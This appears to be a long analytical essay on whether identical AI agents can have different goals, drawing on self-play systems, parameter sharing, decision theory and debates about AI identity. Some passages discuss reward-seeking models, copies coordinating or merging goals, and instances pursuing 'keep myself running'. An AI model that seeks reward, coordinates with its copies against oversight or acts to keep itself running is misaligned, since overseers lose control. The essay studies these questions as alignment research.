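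But suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", and that its values will stay evenly divided unless it asks. Then asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so even the corrected agent prefers not to ask. To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action can change the agent's expected probability that a given utility function is correct, even conditional on some other fact. Without this requirement, one copy might overhear the answer and bake a cake while the other avoided learning it.

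An agent has reasons to welcome learning about its values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that such learning has non-negative expected value, as earlier theorems did for learning about the world. It also argues that describing options in more detail can reveal one that is better by every value the agent holds. Similarly, Ann's and Bob's copies might discover that the site has room for a park on top of an underground car park. They would then agree about this site, but would still have different utility functions and could disagree about the next one.

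### Where the code ends and the input begins

A *universal interpreter* is a program that can read and run any other program. It is an extreme version of the earlier example of a goal stored on an external drive. It makes paperclips if its input is a paperclip maker and plays chess if its input is a chess program. If we count only the interpreter as source code and allow any input, then every agent we could run on it has the same source code. Agents with the same source code can then have different goals, but only in the trivial sense that two computers can run different software.

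Skalse follows ordinary usage, which doesn't settle what counts as source code and what counts as input. Programmers call a Python script source code, even though it is input to the Python interpreter.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* divides a physical agent more usefully, into an architecture and a program. The architecture runs the program and connects it to the environment, so we can treat an interpreter as part of the architecture and the script as the program. The program receives percepts as input and has an internal state, whose starting value depends on the program. On this view, memory that an agent has from the start belongs with its program, while an instruction that arrives later is a percept.

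What Skalse's claim says depends on how much we count as source code:

| What counts as source code | Can copies still have different utility functions? |
|---|---|
| The program only | Yes, trivially, if memory or instructions can supply any goal |
| The program and its stored memory | Yes, and still trivially if instructions can supply any goal |
| The program, its memory and its instructions | Yes, if the goal is indexical, but not if it is simply to make paperclips |
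| All of these and everything the copies observe | Yes, because copies with an indexical goal can still be wired differently, as in the mirror-symmetric room |

If stored memory counts as code, two assistants that have worked for different people for a year no longer have the same source code, so Skalse's claim doesn't apply to them. It does apply to two copies restored from one backup. If the backup contains the sentence "my user is Ann", both copies will serve Ann wherever they run, whereas copies that share only the program could serve different people.

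If instructions count as code, an assistant told to "serve Ann" and one told to "serve Bob" have different source code, so they aren't an example of what Skalse describes. The same would be true of two copies of a language model given different roles. But if both assistants are told to "serve your user", they have the same source code and still work for different people. A company could therefore give its assistants the same source code by replacing the names with "your user", without changing what any of them did.

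Wherever we draw the line, we can ask how the program uses an instruction. Suppose a company wants both of its assistants to serve Ann, but a clerk types "Bob" in one assistant's instructions. If the program treats instructions as evidence of what the company wants, that assistant will start serving Ann when it learns of the mistake. It had the same utility function as the other assistant all along, but a false belief about whom the company wanted it to serve. If the program instead adopts whatever goal it receives, the assistant may keep serving Bob even after it learns of the mistake. We could find out which kind of program it is by showing both assistants the company's original request.

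## One trained network playing opposing sides

Programs that learn a game by *self-play*, or playing against themselves, are real examples of identical agents, whereas most of the examples so far have been imaginary. A single trained network chooses the moves for both players, and one player's win is the other's loss.

### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from little more than their rules. AlphaZero uses a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called *weights*. Training keeps adjusting the weights, and AlphaZero always uses the latest ones for both players. If we count the weights as part of the program, White and Black have the same source code. If we counted only the learning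 method, AlphaZero's shogi and Go players would also have the same source code, even though Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and a network trained on shogi can't play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

For chess, AlphaZero's network receives 119 eight-by-eight grids. For each of the last eight positions, six grids show the current player's pieces, one for each type, and another six show the opponent's. AlphaZero turns the board to face the current player, and one more grid gives that player's colour. From these grids the network calculates a probability for each possible move and a number *v*, which predicts the result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Because the grids show the board from the current player's side, *v* predicts that player's result.

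Suppose White is a queen ahead. When it is White's move, the extra queen appears on a grid of the current player's pieces, and *v* is close to 1. After White moves, the same queen appears on a grid of the opponent's pieces, and *v* is close to −1. AlphaZero tends to choose moves that lead to a good result for the player making them. Let *R* be 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. AlphaZero then favours higher *R* on White's moves and higher −*R* on Black's. These two functions rank all gambles in opposite order.

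We can check this by making one player idle, which in chess means picking legal moves at random. White does worse when White is idle and better when Black is, so *R* is not a common goal. The players might still share the goal of drawing, especially as many people believe that chess is a draw with best play. To rule this out, we can start with White a queen ahead. White should then win if the program plays both sides, and almost certainly lose if White moves at random, so White's play must favour a win for White over a win for Black. If Black starts a queen ahead, the same reasoning shows that Black's play favours a win for Black, so no single utility function of the result fits both cases.

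The opposition is harder to find inside the network. Before each move in a training game, AlphaZero simulates 800 continuations, choosing moves for both sides. It therefore evaluates positions with Black to move while deciding White's move. Suppose it considers giving check with White's queen and then does so. The network evaluates the position after the check at least twice, once during White's search and again when Black has to reply, with the same weights, input and output each time. In White's search, a high value for Black counts against giving check, whereas on Black's turn the same evaluation helps Black find a reply. Whether the calculation helps White or Black depends on whose move it is used to choose, much as a bed controller's effect depended on where its cable led.

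Training doesn't favour either side. It adjusts the weights to bring *v* closer to the actual result and the network's move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The players have opposed goals, but someone who attributed a goal to the training process, as Kenton and colleagues do to a thermostat's designers, would find only one, which is to predict well for whoever is to move.

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It won 25 and drew 25 of its 50 games with White, and won 3 and drew 47 with Black. The same weights played both sides very well, but moving first was a clear advantage.

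### Language models that play against themselves

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) later applied self-play to language models in *SPIRAL*, training them on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker) and a game called Simple Negotiation. One set of weights plays both sides. A *system prompt*, text placed before the rest of the model's input, specifies which player the model is. At the end of a game, one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Liu and colleagues describe this as "using the same model to optimize for opposing objectives".

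Training adjusts the model's weights so that the text it wrote in one role becomes more likely if that role won and less likely if it lost. The goals are opposed because each role is rewarded for its own result. If training had instead rewarded every turn according to the first player's result, the same network with the same prompts would have learned to help the first player win, whichever role it was playing.

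Going first helps in noughts and crosses too, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of the rewards for each role in each game. They call a result good or bad by comparison with that average:

*A* = *R*(role) − *b*(game, role),

where *b* is the average and *A* determines how the weights change. Suppose that the first player averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4. A draw then gives *A* = −0.4 for the first player, who would normally have done better, and 0.4 for the second. A single average for both players would always be zero, because their rewards cancel out, and a draw would teach the model nothing about either role.

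Without the separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. With them, training on the three games raised the average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 expert games raised it only to 39.7%. Calculating expected values and working through cases help either side, so opposed players can share most of their skills. The scores don't measure what the model was optimising for in either role.

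Of the games, Simple Negotiation is the closest to the case in which two copies of an assistant bargain for rival clients. In ordinary bargaining both clients can gain from a deal, but Liu and colleagues score this game like the others, as a win for one player and a loss for the other, or as a draw. Training therefore rewards a player for finishing ahead of its twin and gives nothing extra for a deal that benefits both. In the example of the two trays of ore, this encourages the goal *a* − *b* rather than *a*. If each player's reward had been the value of its final holdings, the copies would still have had different utility functions, but they would have had a reason to look for trades that benefited both.

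Someone who counts prompts as source code can deny that the two roles run the same code. This objection is weaker for AlphaZero, whose two players differ only in how the board is presented to them.

### Sharing one policy among many agents

In games with more players, one network commonly controls all of them, a method called *parameter sharing*. If every player receives the same observation, the network will produce the same output for each, which is a problem when they have different jobs. The usual remedy is to add an identifier to each player's observations.

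Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this is enough in principle. Suppose that agent *i* would do best to follow the policy π*ᵢ*, which gives a probability to each action *a* after an observation *o*. Attaching the identifier turns the observation into the pair (*o*, *i*), and no two agents can ever receive the same pair. We can then define a single policy as

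π((*o*, *i*), *a*) = π*ᵢ*(*o*, *a*).

This policy looks up who the agent is and does whatever is best for that agent. The construction works for any set of goals, including directly opposed ones, so agents that can tell which of them they are can share a policy however much their goals differ. The proof shows that a suitable policy exists, but a real network has limited capacity and might not learn it.

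Whether the agents' goals differ depends largely on how the designers assign rewards. If ten warehouse robots share one network and receive a team reward, all ten get a point whenever any of them delivers a parcel, so a robot has no reason to prevent another from picking one up. Under individual rewards, a robot gets a point only for its own deliveries, so two robots may race for the same parcel. Terry and colleagues point out that in a purely competitive game, parameter sharing with identifiers is equivalent to a simple form of self-play.

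They also tested how best to identify the agents in five video games. They tried four ways of marking the image an agent sees, such as adding a layer that is entirely black or entirely white depending on the agent's type, and compared these with leaving the image alone. An automated search looked for the best combination of marking and training settings in each game, and they then ran the ten best combinations again:

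| Game | Players | How many of the ten best used an identifier | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospector | Bankers and prospectors, who cooperate to bank gold | 10 | 2.4 to 40.1 |
| Entombed Cooperative | Two identical agents, who cooperate | 4 | 3.6 to 6.3 |
| Pong | Two opponents | 10 | −21.0 to −18.5 |

In Prospector, where the agents have different jobs, the three best combinations all used the black or white layer and scored between 29 and 40, while no other marking scored more than about 12. In Entombed Cooperative, where the agents have the same job, most of the best combinations used no identifier. Pong would be the most relevant game here because its players have opposed goals. But Terry and colleagues scored the trained players against the game's built-in opponent, and a score of −21 means losing every point. None of the networks had learned to play well, so the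 result provides very little evidence about how to identify opponents.

The searches also varied many settings at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the identifier. Terry and colleagues disclose a software bug that may have delayed some observations by one frame. They did not repeat the experiments, because of the cost and because they thought the bug was unlikely to have mattered much.

Other researchers have found that an identifier isn't always enough in practice. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023) say in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that simple sharing makes it hard for agents with different tasks to develop sufficiently different strategies. Their method gives each type of agent its own region of a shared network. The method in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) groups the agents and lets only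 those with similar tasks share a network. Sharing weights can therefore make agents more alike than their rewards require. This happens because training is difficult, and designers can avoid it without giving the agents a common goal.

Li and colleagues' method makes it debatable what "the same source code" means, because every agent carries the entire network but agents of different types use different parts of it. A chess program could similarly contain one set of instructions for White and another for Black, and begin by checking which colour it had. Two copies of that file would have identical source code, but most people would say that the file held two programs. AlphaZero is a more convincing example of one program playing both sides, because most of what it has learned about chess applies to either side.

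### How many agents are there?

Someone might deny that one network playing both sides counts as two agents. Hebbar and Shlegeris, in *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, argue that this question conflates several distinctions. Two outputs may come from the same weights or the same *context*, the text a language model is processing. They may depend on the same *activations*, the intermediate results a network calculates as it reads, or draw on the same stored memory. Training may reward them together or separately. They may also have the same role in training, meaning that the model receives the same kind of incentive in both situations.

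These can come apart in almost any combination. The table compares the two self-play systems with three examples from Hebbar and Shlegeris:

| Case | Weights | Activations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black in AlphaZero | Same | Separate | Opposed |
| The two roles in Liu and colleagues' games | Same | Separate | Opposed |
| One model playing red, blue and green in a single text | Same | Shared | Separate |
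| Two instances of GPT that solve parts of a problem and earn a reward if the whole is right | Same | Separate | Shared |
| Claude and GPT taking turns as a single player | Different | Separate | Shared |

We can't tell whether two players have the same reward by checking whether they have the same weights.

Roles in training are easy to confuse with rewards. When two instances of a model debate in front of a judge, each has the goal "persuade the judge that I am right". In that sense they have the same role, and the judge has a different one. But if only one debater can win, their rewards are opposed. In terms of the earlier distinction, the debaters want the same thing in their own terms but push the world in different directions.

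In the three-colour example, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) plays a game as red, blue and green in turn, and each colour has its own objective. Training adjusts each colour's moves according to that colour's reward. The red moves can therefore form a joint strategy for getting red reward, and training doesn't directly reinforce them for helping green.

However, the three players share activations. When the model chooses a green move, it uses what it computed while reading the earlier red and blue moves. Training for green's reward will therefore also change how the network processes red's moves, unless the trainers prevent this. Hebbar and Shlegeris conclude that training pushes almost all the processing before the network's last layers to help all three players. We can therefore distinguish the players by their moves, but not by locating a separate part of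 the network for each.

Players that share too much may not be able to compete. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fight, with a point for each hit. He finds it hard to produce a real fight, because the part of the mind that controls one hand knows too much about what the other will do. Pretending to fight is much easier. He takes this as a warning for safety schemes that set AI systems against one another, because game theory's predictions depend on how we identify the players.

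AlphaZero is trying to win when it plays itself, just as it clearly is when it plays Stockfish. It chooses its moves from the position on the board and has no information about who its opponent is, so it plays the same way against both, apart from the random variation it adds in training. We could run White on one computer and Black on another without changing how either played. Chess players can both see the whole position, but in Kuhn poker the players hold different information, so a network that carried activations from one player's hand over to the other's would spoil the game.

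A game of self-play has two agents if we count them by the outcome their moves promote, but only one if we count by weights. On the first count, AlphaZero gives Skalse the example he needs of two agents with identical source code and different utility functions. Someone who insists that one set of weights is always one agent can avoid his conclusion, but they would have to describe that agent as trying both to win and to lose the same game.

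### Reward for this episode or for every instance

The board shows which side a chess program is playing, but it is much less clear whose success a language model would pursue if it came to pursue reward. Redwood Research describes a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours actions the model believes will lead to high reward. This description is only for predicting behaviour and doesn't specify the mechanism inside the model. Turner doubts that training generally produces this motivation. If it does, the model might pursue reward only for the current *episode*, usually one attempt at one task, or for every instance that shares its weights.

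Two copies have different utility functions if each optimises only the reward from its current episode, but the same one if both optimise the reward across all instances. For example, suppose two copies write different parts of a program, and each would earn 6 points by working alone. If the first copy spends some time helping the second, it earns 5 points and the second earns 9. The first copy will help if it optimises the total reward, which rises from 12 to 14, but not if it optimises only its own, which falls from 6 to 5.

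Both goals recommend the same actions when episodes don't affect one another, and most don't. Hebbar and Shlegeris note that, even when two episodes use the same reward function, training doesn't use the reward from one to adjust the model's actions in the other. So a model trained entirely on separate tasks could end up with either goal, just as a program that always divided ten units of ore with its twin could be maximising *a* or *a* − *b*.

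In 2026, researchers disagreed about which goal is more likely. One argument for the wider goal is that the text models first learn from tends to refer to an AI system by a single name, as though all its instances were one individual. Developers then often train the model to keep the same character in every conversation. If it later learns to seek reward, it may already have a notion of itself that includes all its instances. A model that reflects on its goals might also be more likely to keep the wider one, because the boundary between episodes is fairly arbitrary.

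One argument for the narrower goal is that training is likely to involve several instances at once more often. If each instance is rewarded for its own part of a project, training will discourage it from helping the others at its own expense. Thinking about other episodes also takes effort and rarely changes what the model should do in the current one. Since both goals aim at reward, a model could move from the wider goal to the narrower one by changing what it counts as itself, which might not take much training. One tentative estimate is that reward-seeking models in the near future have a 55% chance of seeking reward for the current episode and a 45% chance of seeking it for something wider.

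Meinke, who was answering a different argument for indexical goals, thinks early training on text could just as well favour goals about something in the real world over versions of those goals confined to the current run. Since people cite early training in support of both conclusions, it is probably weak evidence for either. The mix of later training matters more. Meinke expects delegation to outweigh competition in that mix, and developers can at least find out how often they reward instances separately for work that affects other instances.

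OpenAI has described a way to test whether a model seeks reward at all. Researchers further train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents imply that the grader prefers one kind of answer, and the other copy's documents imply the opposite. If each copy then gives the answers it has learned the grader prefers, this suggests that both are seeking reward. Their behaviour would differ because their beliefs differ, as with the copies that sent one truck to two mines. To find out whose reward a model seeks, we would also need the earlier test, in which it can send reward to a twin.

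### What a language model counts as itself

A language model could count every instance that shares its weights as itself, but *The Artificial Self* lists other possibilities, including a single conversation, a character that could run on different weights, a model together with its tools and memory, and a series of models that succeed one another under the same name. The choice affects what an indexical goal requires. For example, two instances might both have the goal "keep myself running" when there is only enough computing power to continue one of their conversations. They are rivals if each identifies with its own conversation, but if both identify with the weights, continuing either conversation satisfies both goals.

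The experiments in *The Artificial Self* suggest that a model's weights do not settle which identity it adopts. Telling a model to adopt a different coherent identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. Models generally preferred coherent identities to incoherent ones, but different models tended towards different identities. A model's description of its own nature could also shift to match the assumptions of the person it was talking to, even in conversations unrelated to AI identity.

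A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, added logical contradictions to descriptions of the same kinds of identity, then let models choose from various mixtures of coherent and contradictory descriptions. Its finding that incoherent identities can be stable means we can't assume that a model will eventually settle on whichever notion of itself makes the most sense.

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what it will work towards, and a change in behaviour after a new prompt might reflect obedience rather than a new sense of self. But either would be enough to make two copies pursue different outcomes. If one copy is told in its prompt that it is the current conversation and the other that it is the weights, the goal "keep myself running" can lead them to pursue different states of the world, even though their weights and the wording of their goal are the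 same.

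## Copies that decide before knowing which copy they are

In the earlier cases, each copy acted after its wiring, inputs or role had given it a particular place in the world. But a program that has just started and has received no input cannot tell which copy it is. cousin_it, another commenter on Skalse's post, argued that a very smart agent would rewrite itself at this point, before observing anything, to maximise a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, weighting each by its prior probability of being that copy. On this view, identical agents can have different utility functions only if they aren't very smart.

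### Merging goals at startup

Suppose there are *n* copies, *uᵢ* is the selfish utility function of copy *i*, and *pᵢ* is the probability that an agent gives, at startup, to being copy *i*. The merged function is

*U*(*s*) = *p*₁ · *u*₁(*s*) + … + *pₙ* · *uₙ*(*s*).

Copies of one program have the same prior, so they choose the same weights and end up with the same utility function. If the two copies that gathered ore for themselves had each thought at startup that they were equally likely to be A or B, both would have adopted ½*a* + ½*b*. They would have no reason to race each other for ten units, and A would give up one unit so that B could gain two. The weights don't have to be equal for the copies to agree. If each thought at startup that it was A with probability 0.8, both would adopt 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*, and B would carry its ore to A's tray.

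A selfish agent has this reason to merge only while it doesn't know which copy it is. Once A knows that it is A, it gains nothing by starting to count B's ore, so it has to rewrite itself before any input reveals which copy it is.

Skalse replied that agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate whenever enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than conflict. They might cooperate through *acausal trade*, in which agents that cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Adopting a shared utility function might be a very efficient way to do this. But the argument applies to any agents with different preferences, whether or not they are copies. By the same argument, he said, we should rarely expect to find two very intelligent agents with different utility functions.

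cousin_it answered that copies are a special case. Agents with identical source code reason identically until they observe something, so their agreement "barely feels like trade at all". Each simply makes its preferences *updateless*, which means that it goes on judging its options as it would have judged them before its observations. Nobody, cousin_it added, could yet formalise acausal trade between agents with different source code.

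The idea comes from *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed. An ordinary agent observes something, revises its probabilities and then picks the best action. An updateless agent picks a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every input it might receive, and follows that policy whatever it later learns. It chooses the policy π that maximises

sum over *w* of *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, π),

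where *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of the possible world *w*, and *U*(*w*, π) is the utility of that world if every copy in it follows π. The policy can tell copy A to do one thing and copy B another, but one calculation settles both instructions.

cousin_it is right that this is easier than a bargain between strangers. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that agents who differ may disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, and so have to negotiate. Identical agents avoid this problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense if both follow the same strategy. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* draws the line in a similar place. It argues that UDT makes real sense when there is only one agent, and that the concept breaks down when there are several. Against an opponent that does update,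 a UDT agent may even behave as a bully. The harmony between copies therefore depends on their having the same code and the same ignorance, and we can't expect it from updateless agents in general.

Chris van Merwijk made three objections to cousin_it's argument. An agent may have to process observations before it can rewrite itself, for example if it needs an external device to make the changes. It may not know that it has copies. And many plausible designs would need a major change of architecture to get a new utility function. Two human sociopaths, for example, could not adopt the average of their goals without significantly changing their brains. He thought it imprudent to assume that future AI systems could merge like this, and expected that most could not.

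The second objection is weaker than it looks, because an agent doesn't need to be sure that it has a twin. It can adopt the rule "if I turn out to have a twin, count its holdings equally with mine", and it loses nothing by doing so if there is no twin. Only an agent that never considers that it might have a twin can't adopt the rule. The other two objections seem sound, and cousin_it replied only that the argument was mostly about idealised UDT agents, not humans.

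That reply applies only to idealised UDT agents, and none of the thermostats, trained networks or assistants in the earlier cases is one. Even for ideal agents, it assumes the copies start with different selfish utilities, since otherwise there would be nothing to merge. After merging, the copies run a new program and share its goal. This makes it doubtful that very smart agents would keep running Skalse's program, but his description of two copies that do run it can still be correct.

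### One unit for me or two for the other copy

Copying gives a selfish agent a reason to change itself, even when it has been running for years. In the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai described an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy.

Before the copying, suppose that the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy. If the chooser takes the unit for itself, the egoist expects

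0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

If the chooser gives two units to the other, the egoist expects

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The original therefore hopes that the chooser will be generous. But after the copying, the chooser knows which copy it is. If it is still an egoist, it will keep one unit rather than have none. So the original would want to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

We can extend the example by letting both copies choose at the same time. Each copy then receives one unit if it keeps its own, and two more if its twin is generous:

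| This copy's choice | If the twin gives two | If the twin keeps one |
|---|---|---|
| Give two to the twin | 2 | 0 |
| Keep one | 3 | 1 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. A copy always ends up with one more unit if it keeps its unit than if it gives it away, but both copies get two units if they both give and only one if they both keep.

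David Lewis thought in 1979 that being selfish in this dilemma was rational even against a near-perfect replica, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that if both players know they reason alike, each should expect the other to reach the same decision, so the only real possibilities are that both get two units or both get one. He called this superrationality. Armstrong thinks there are strong arguments for it when the players are identical and both know it.

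Lewis and Hofstadter disagreed about what to do, but the dilemma requires the twins to have different utility functions. If both twins wanted to maximise the pair's total pleasure, the outcomes would be worth 4 if both gave, 3 if only one did and 2 if neither did. Giving would then be best whatever the other twin did, so there would be no dilemma. Anyone who accepts that two exact copies can face a Prisoner's Dilemma must therefore accept Skalse's conclusion.

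### Sharing a goal or expecting a twin to do the same

If we see both copies give two units, we can't tell whether they have merged their goals. They may still be selfish and give only because each expects its twin to do the same. To distinguish these explanations, we can return to Wei Dai's original version, in which only one copy has a choice, and tell that copy that it is the chooser:

| Kind of copy | Both copies choose | Only this copy chooses, and knows it |
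|---|---|---|
| Merged: maximises the pair's total | Gives two | Gives two |
| Selfish, but expects its twin to choose alike | Gives two | Keeps one |
| Selfish, and treats its twin's choice as independent | Keeps one | Keeps one |

The copy in the second row gave because its giving was a sign that it would receive. When its twin has no choice, it would receive nothing, so it keeps the unit. A merged copy gives in both situations, because two units for the twin are worth more to the pair than one unit kept.

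A selfish, updateless agent behaves like the copy in the first row. It decided to give before it knew which copy it would be, when giving was worth 1 and keeping was worth 0.5, and it still gives after learning that it is the chooser. Skalse's definition depends on which states an agent pushes towards, and this chooser brings about two units for its twin and none for itself. Without that definition, we could describe the agent as having a selfish goal and an unusual way of pursuing it.

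Selfish copies that give because they expect their twins to do the same are a difficult case for the idling test. Suppose both are giving and we replace one with an idle copy, while its twin receives the same input as before. The twin still gives, so the idled copy still gets two units, but the twin now gets none. According to the test, the selfish copy's work had been raising its twin's pleasure and not its own. The test measures what changes when one instance stops and the other carries on, whereas the copy decided by comparing the outcome if both give with the outcome if both keep. "Pushing" can therefore mean the effects of one instance's actions or the effects of the decision that both instances reach, an ambiguity that Skalse didn't discuss.

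### Three designs for a selfish agent

In his post, Wei Dai described three ways to build a selfish agent in current theory. The agent's utility can depend on its perceptions, as AIXI's does. It can depend on the state of the world by a fixed rule, in which the agent's creator includes a detailed description of the agent when creating it. Or it can depend on the state of the world by a rule that changes with experience. An agent of this last kind starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

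Two exact copies don't stand in the same relation to each other under all of these designs:

| Design | What two exact copies optimise | What the chooser does, knowing that it is the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from perceptions | Each optimises its own perceptions | Keeps one |
| Fixed description of the original | Both optimise the original's good | Keeps one if it is the original, gives two if it is the duplicate |
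| Concern that narrows with each observation | Both optimise the same function until their observations differ | Keeps one |

With the first design, the copies are in the same position as the two robots with their own reward registers.

If a fixed description determines whom the agents serve, both copies can end up serving the same one. Suppose the description specifies the body that left a certain workshop on a certain day, and the duplicate has a newer body. The duplicate will then work for the original. To someone who met only one of them, the original would seem an ordinary selfish agent and the duplicate a devoted servant, although their code is identical. Even if neither copy knows which it is, both will give in the choice above, because at even odds giving has an expected value of 1 to the original and keeping the unit has an expected value of 0.5. If the description mentions only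 character and memories, the duplicate fits it just as well. The rule then has to specify what to do when two individuals match, but the same rule applies to both copies, so they still share a utility function.

A commenter on the post suggested that an agent doesn't need a description of itself because it can point to itself. What its goal refers to would then depend on where the goal is stored, just as the same position in memory can hold different data on two computers. Copies of such an agent would, like Skalse's, have different goals despite sharing the same source code.

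Copies with the third design share a goal for as long as they see the same things. In the mirror-symmetric room, where A and B received identical inputs, each would go on caring about the other indefinitely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would give if they received exactly the same offer. If one saw a red door and the other saw a blue door, the first would stop caring about anyone who hadn't seen the red door, and their goals would differ. For this kind of agent, an input that carries no useful information about ore or pleasure can still change what it is trying to achieve.

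### Freezing and rewinding

According to Wei Dai, agents with the first and third designs are not *reflectively consistent*. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would choose to keep its own way of making decisions when it had the power to change it. His evidence is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

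0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that cares only about worlds that fit what it has seen will refuse to pay once it has seen tails. A commenter illustrated this with a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each side of the coin. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the heads environment a probability of zero, so all it expects from paying is a $100 loss.

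It is less clear what the real AIXI would do. Another commenter pointed out that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of itself. When challenged, the commenter agreed that its behaviour in such puzzles would depend on how one specified the problem. But if AIXI can't represent its copies, it can't reason its way to merging with them, which is an extreme case of van Merwijk's second objection.

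An agent with the third design could repair its inconsistency by *freezing* its values. It would write down whom it currently cares about and never change the list, which would turn it into an agent with the second design. Wei Dai expects that an AI would do this, since it would judge the change by its current values. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and *rewind* them to an earlier state. Someone who rewound to before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Wei Dai also mentions that someone might keep the inconsistent way of deciding because they value not having too alien a decision theory. He did not know which option to recommend.

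The two repairs affect identical copies differently. Suppose one copy has seen the red door and the other the blue door. If they freeze their values, the first writes "the agent that saw the red door" into its program and the second writes "the agent that saw the blue door", so they still have different utility functions but no longer have the same source code. If they rewind, they have the same code and the same utility function. Both repairs therefore end the situation Skalse described. An agent that froze its values before it was copied would pass the same description to both copies, and they would share a goal from the start.

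Making the words "whoever is running this program here" a permanent part of an agent's program would not help, because they refer to a different individual in each copy. The agent would face Wei Dai's choice again the next time someone copied it.

### Armstrong's coupon

A year before Skalse's post, Armstrong observed that identical agents can have different preferences. His example was two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If we replaced "my country" with each country's name, the nationalists would no longer be identical, and the same happens to copies when they freeze their values.

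Armstrong asked how copies should act when they can't tell which copy they are. In one version of his problem, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person, who is equally likely to be "Sleeping Beauty" or "Snow White". If it lands tails, the machine creates both, in identical rooms. The two are exactly alike apart from these labels, which they can't see. Each person who exists can buy a coupon for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

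Philosophers disagree about what probability such a person should give to tails. Some say one half, because the coin is fair, and others say two thirds, because two of the three people who might be asking the question exist after tails. Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* avoids the dispute. It uses only the ordinary probabilities of the coin, the copies' utility functions, and the fact that identical copies in identical rooms will decide alike. For copies who want money for a shared cause, a decision to buy gains (1 − *x*) twice after tails and loses *x* once after heads, so its expected value is

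½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2.

This is positive if the coupon costs less than about 67 pence. Other goals give other limits:

| What each copy cares about | Value of a decision to buy | Buys below |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a shared cause, or the copies' total welfare | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 67p |
| The copies' average welfare | ½ − *x* | 50p |
| Only one body, and nothing in worlds where that body doesn't exist | ½ − 3*x*/4 | 67p |
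| Itself where both exist, and whichever copy exists where only one does | ½ − *x* | 50p |

The last two rows are forms of selfishness. In the third row, Sleeping Beauty doesn't mind if Snow White loses money after heads, because Sleeping Beauty doesn't exist in that world. In the fourth row she does mind, because Snow White is then the only person who is psychologically like her. In both rows she ignores the other copy after tails. Armstrong treats the two as alternative definitions of selfishness, which he says is much harder to define than altruism.

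The value in the third row is half the value in the first, so copies of these two kinds will make the same decision at every price. Of the two, only the first kind share a utility function, but nobody could tell this from which coupons they buy. The copies that divided ten units of ore posed a similar problem, because their behaviour fitted several goals.

The results for selfish copies are also less secure. For copies that share a goal, Armstrong needs to assume only that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision, and that it doesn't matter how a problem came about. Selfish copies have different preferences, so the first assumption doesn't cover them. He adds a principle that agents should make the same decision in two situations if both offer the same possible joint decisions, with the same results for each agent. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle,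 and suggests treating it as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow.

His theory also covers agents that are not identical. A *linking* is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach, and it is *self-confirming* if it becomes true when both agents believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming for twins, because both will give if they believe it, but "We will decide differently" is not, because both would keep their units if they believed it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises its own expected utility. It can therefore cooperate with its twin without adopting its twin's goal.

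Sleeping Beauty's position also affects a selfish copy's goal when she learns it. Wei Dai asked Armstrong what she should do if we tell her that she is in Room 1, the room that the machine fills however the coin lands, and offer her a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Suppose she considers this offer in advance, and counts only half of the price after tails because she might be the person in Room 2, who never has to pay. The ticket is then worth

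½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*/2 = ½ − 3*x*/4,

so she would commit herself to paying up to 67 pence. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she counts the whole price, and the ticket is worth ½ − *x*. At 60 pence she would commit to buying and then wish she hadn't. Armstrong's explanation was that the news had changed her utility as well as her information. A copy who cared about the pair's total money would pay up to 50 pence both before and after the news.

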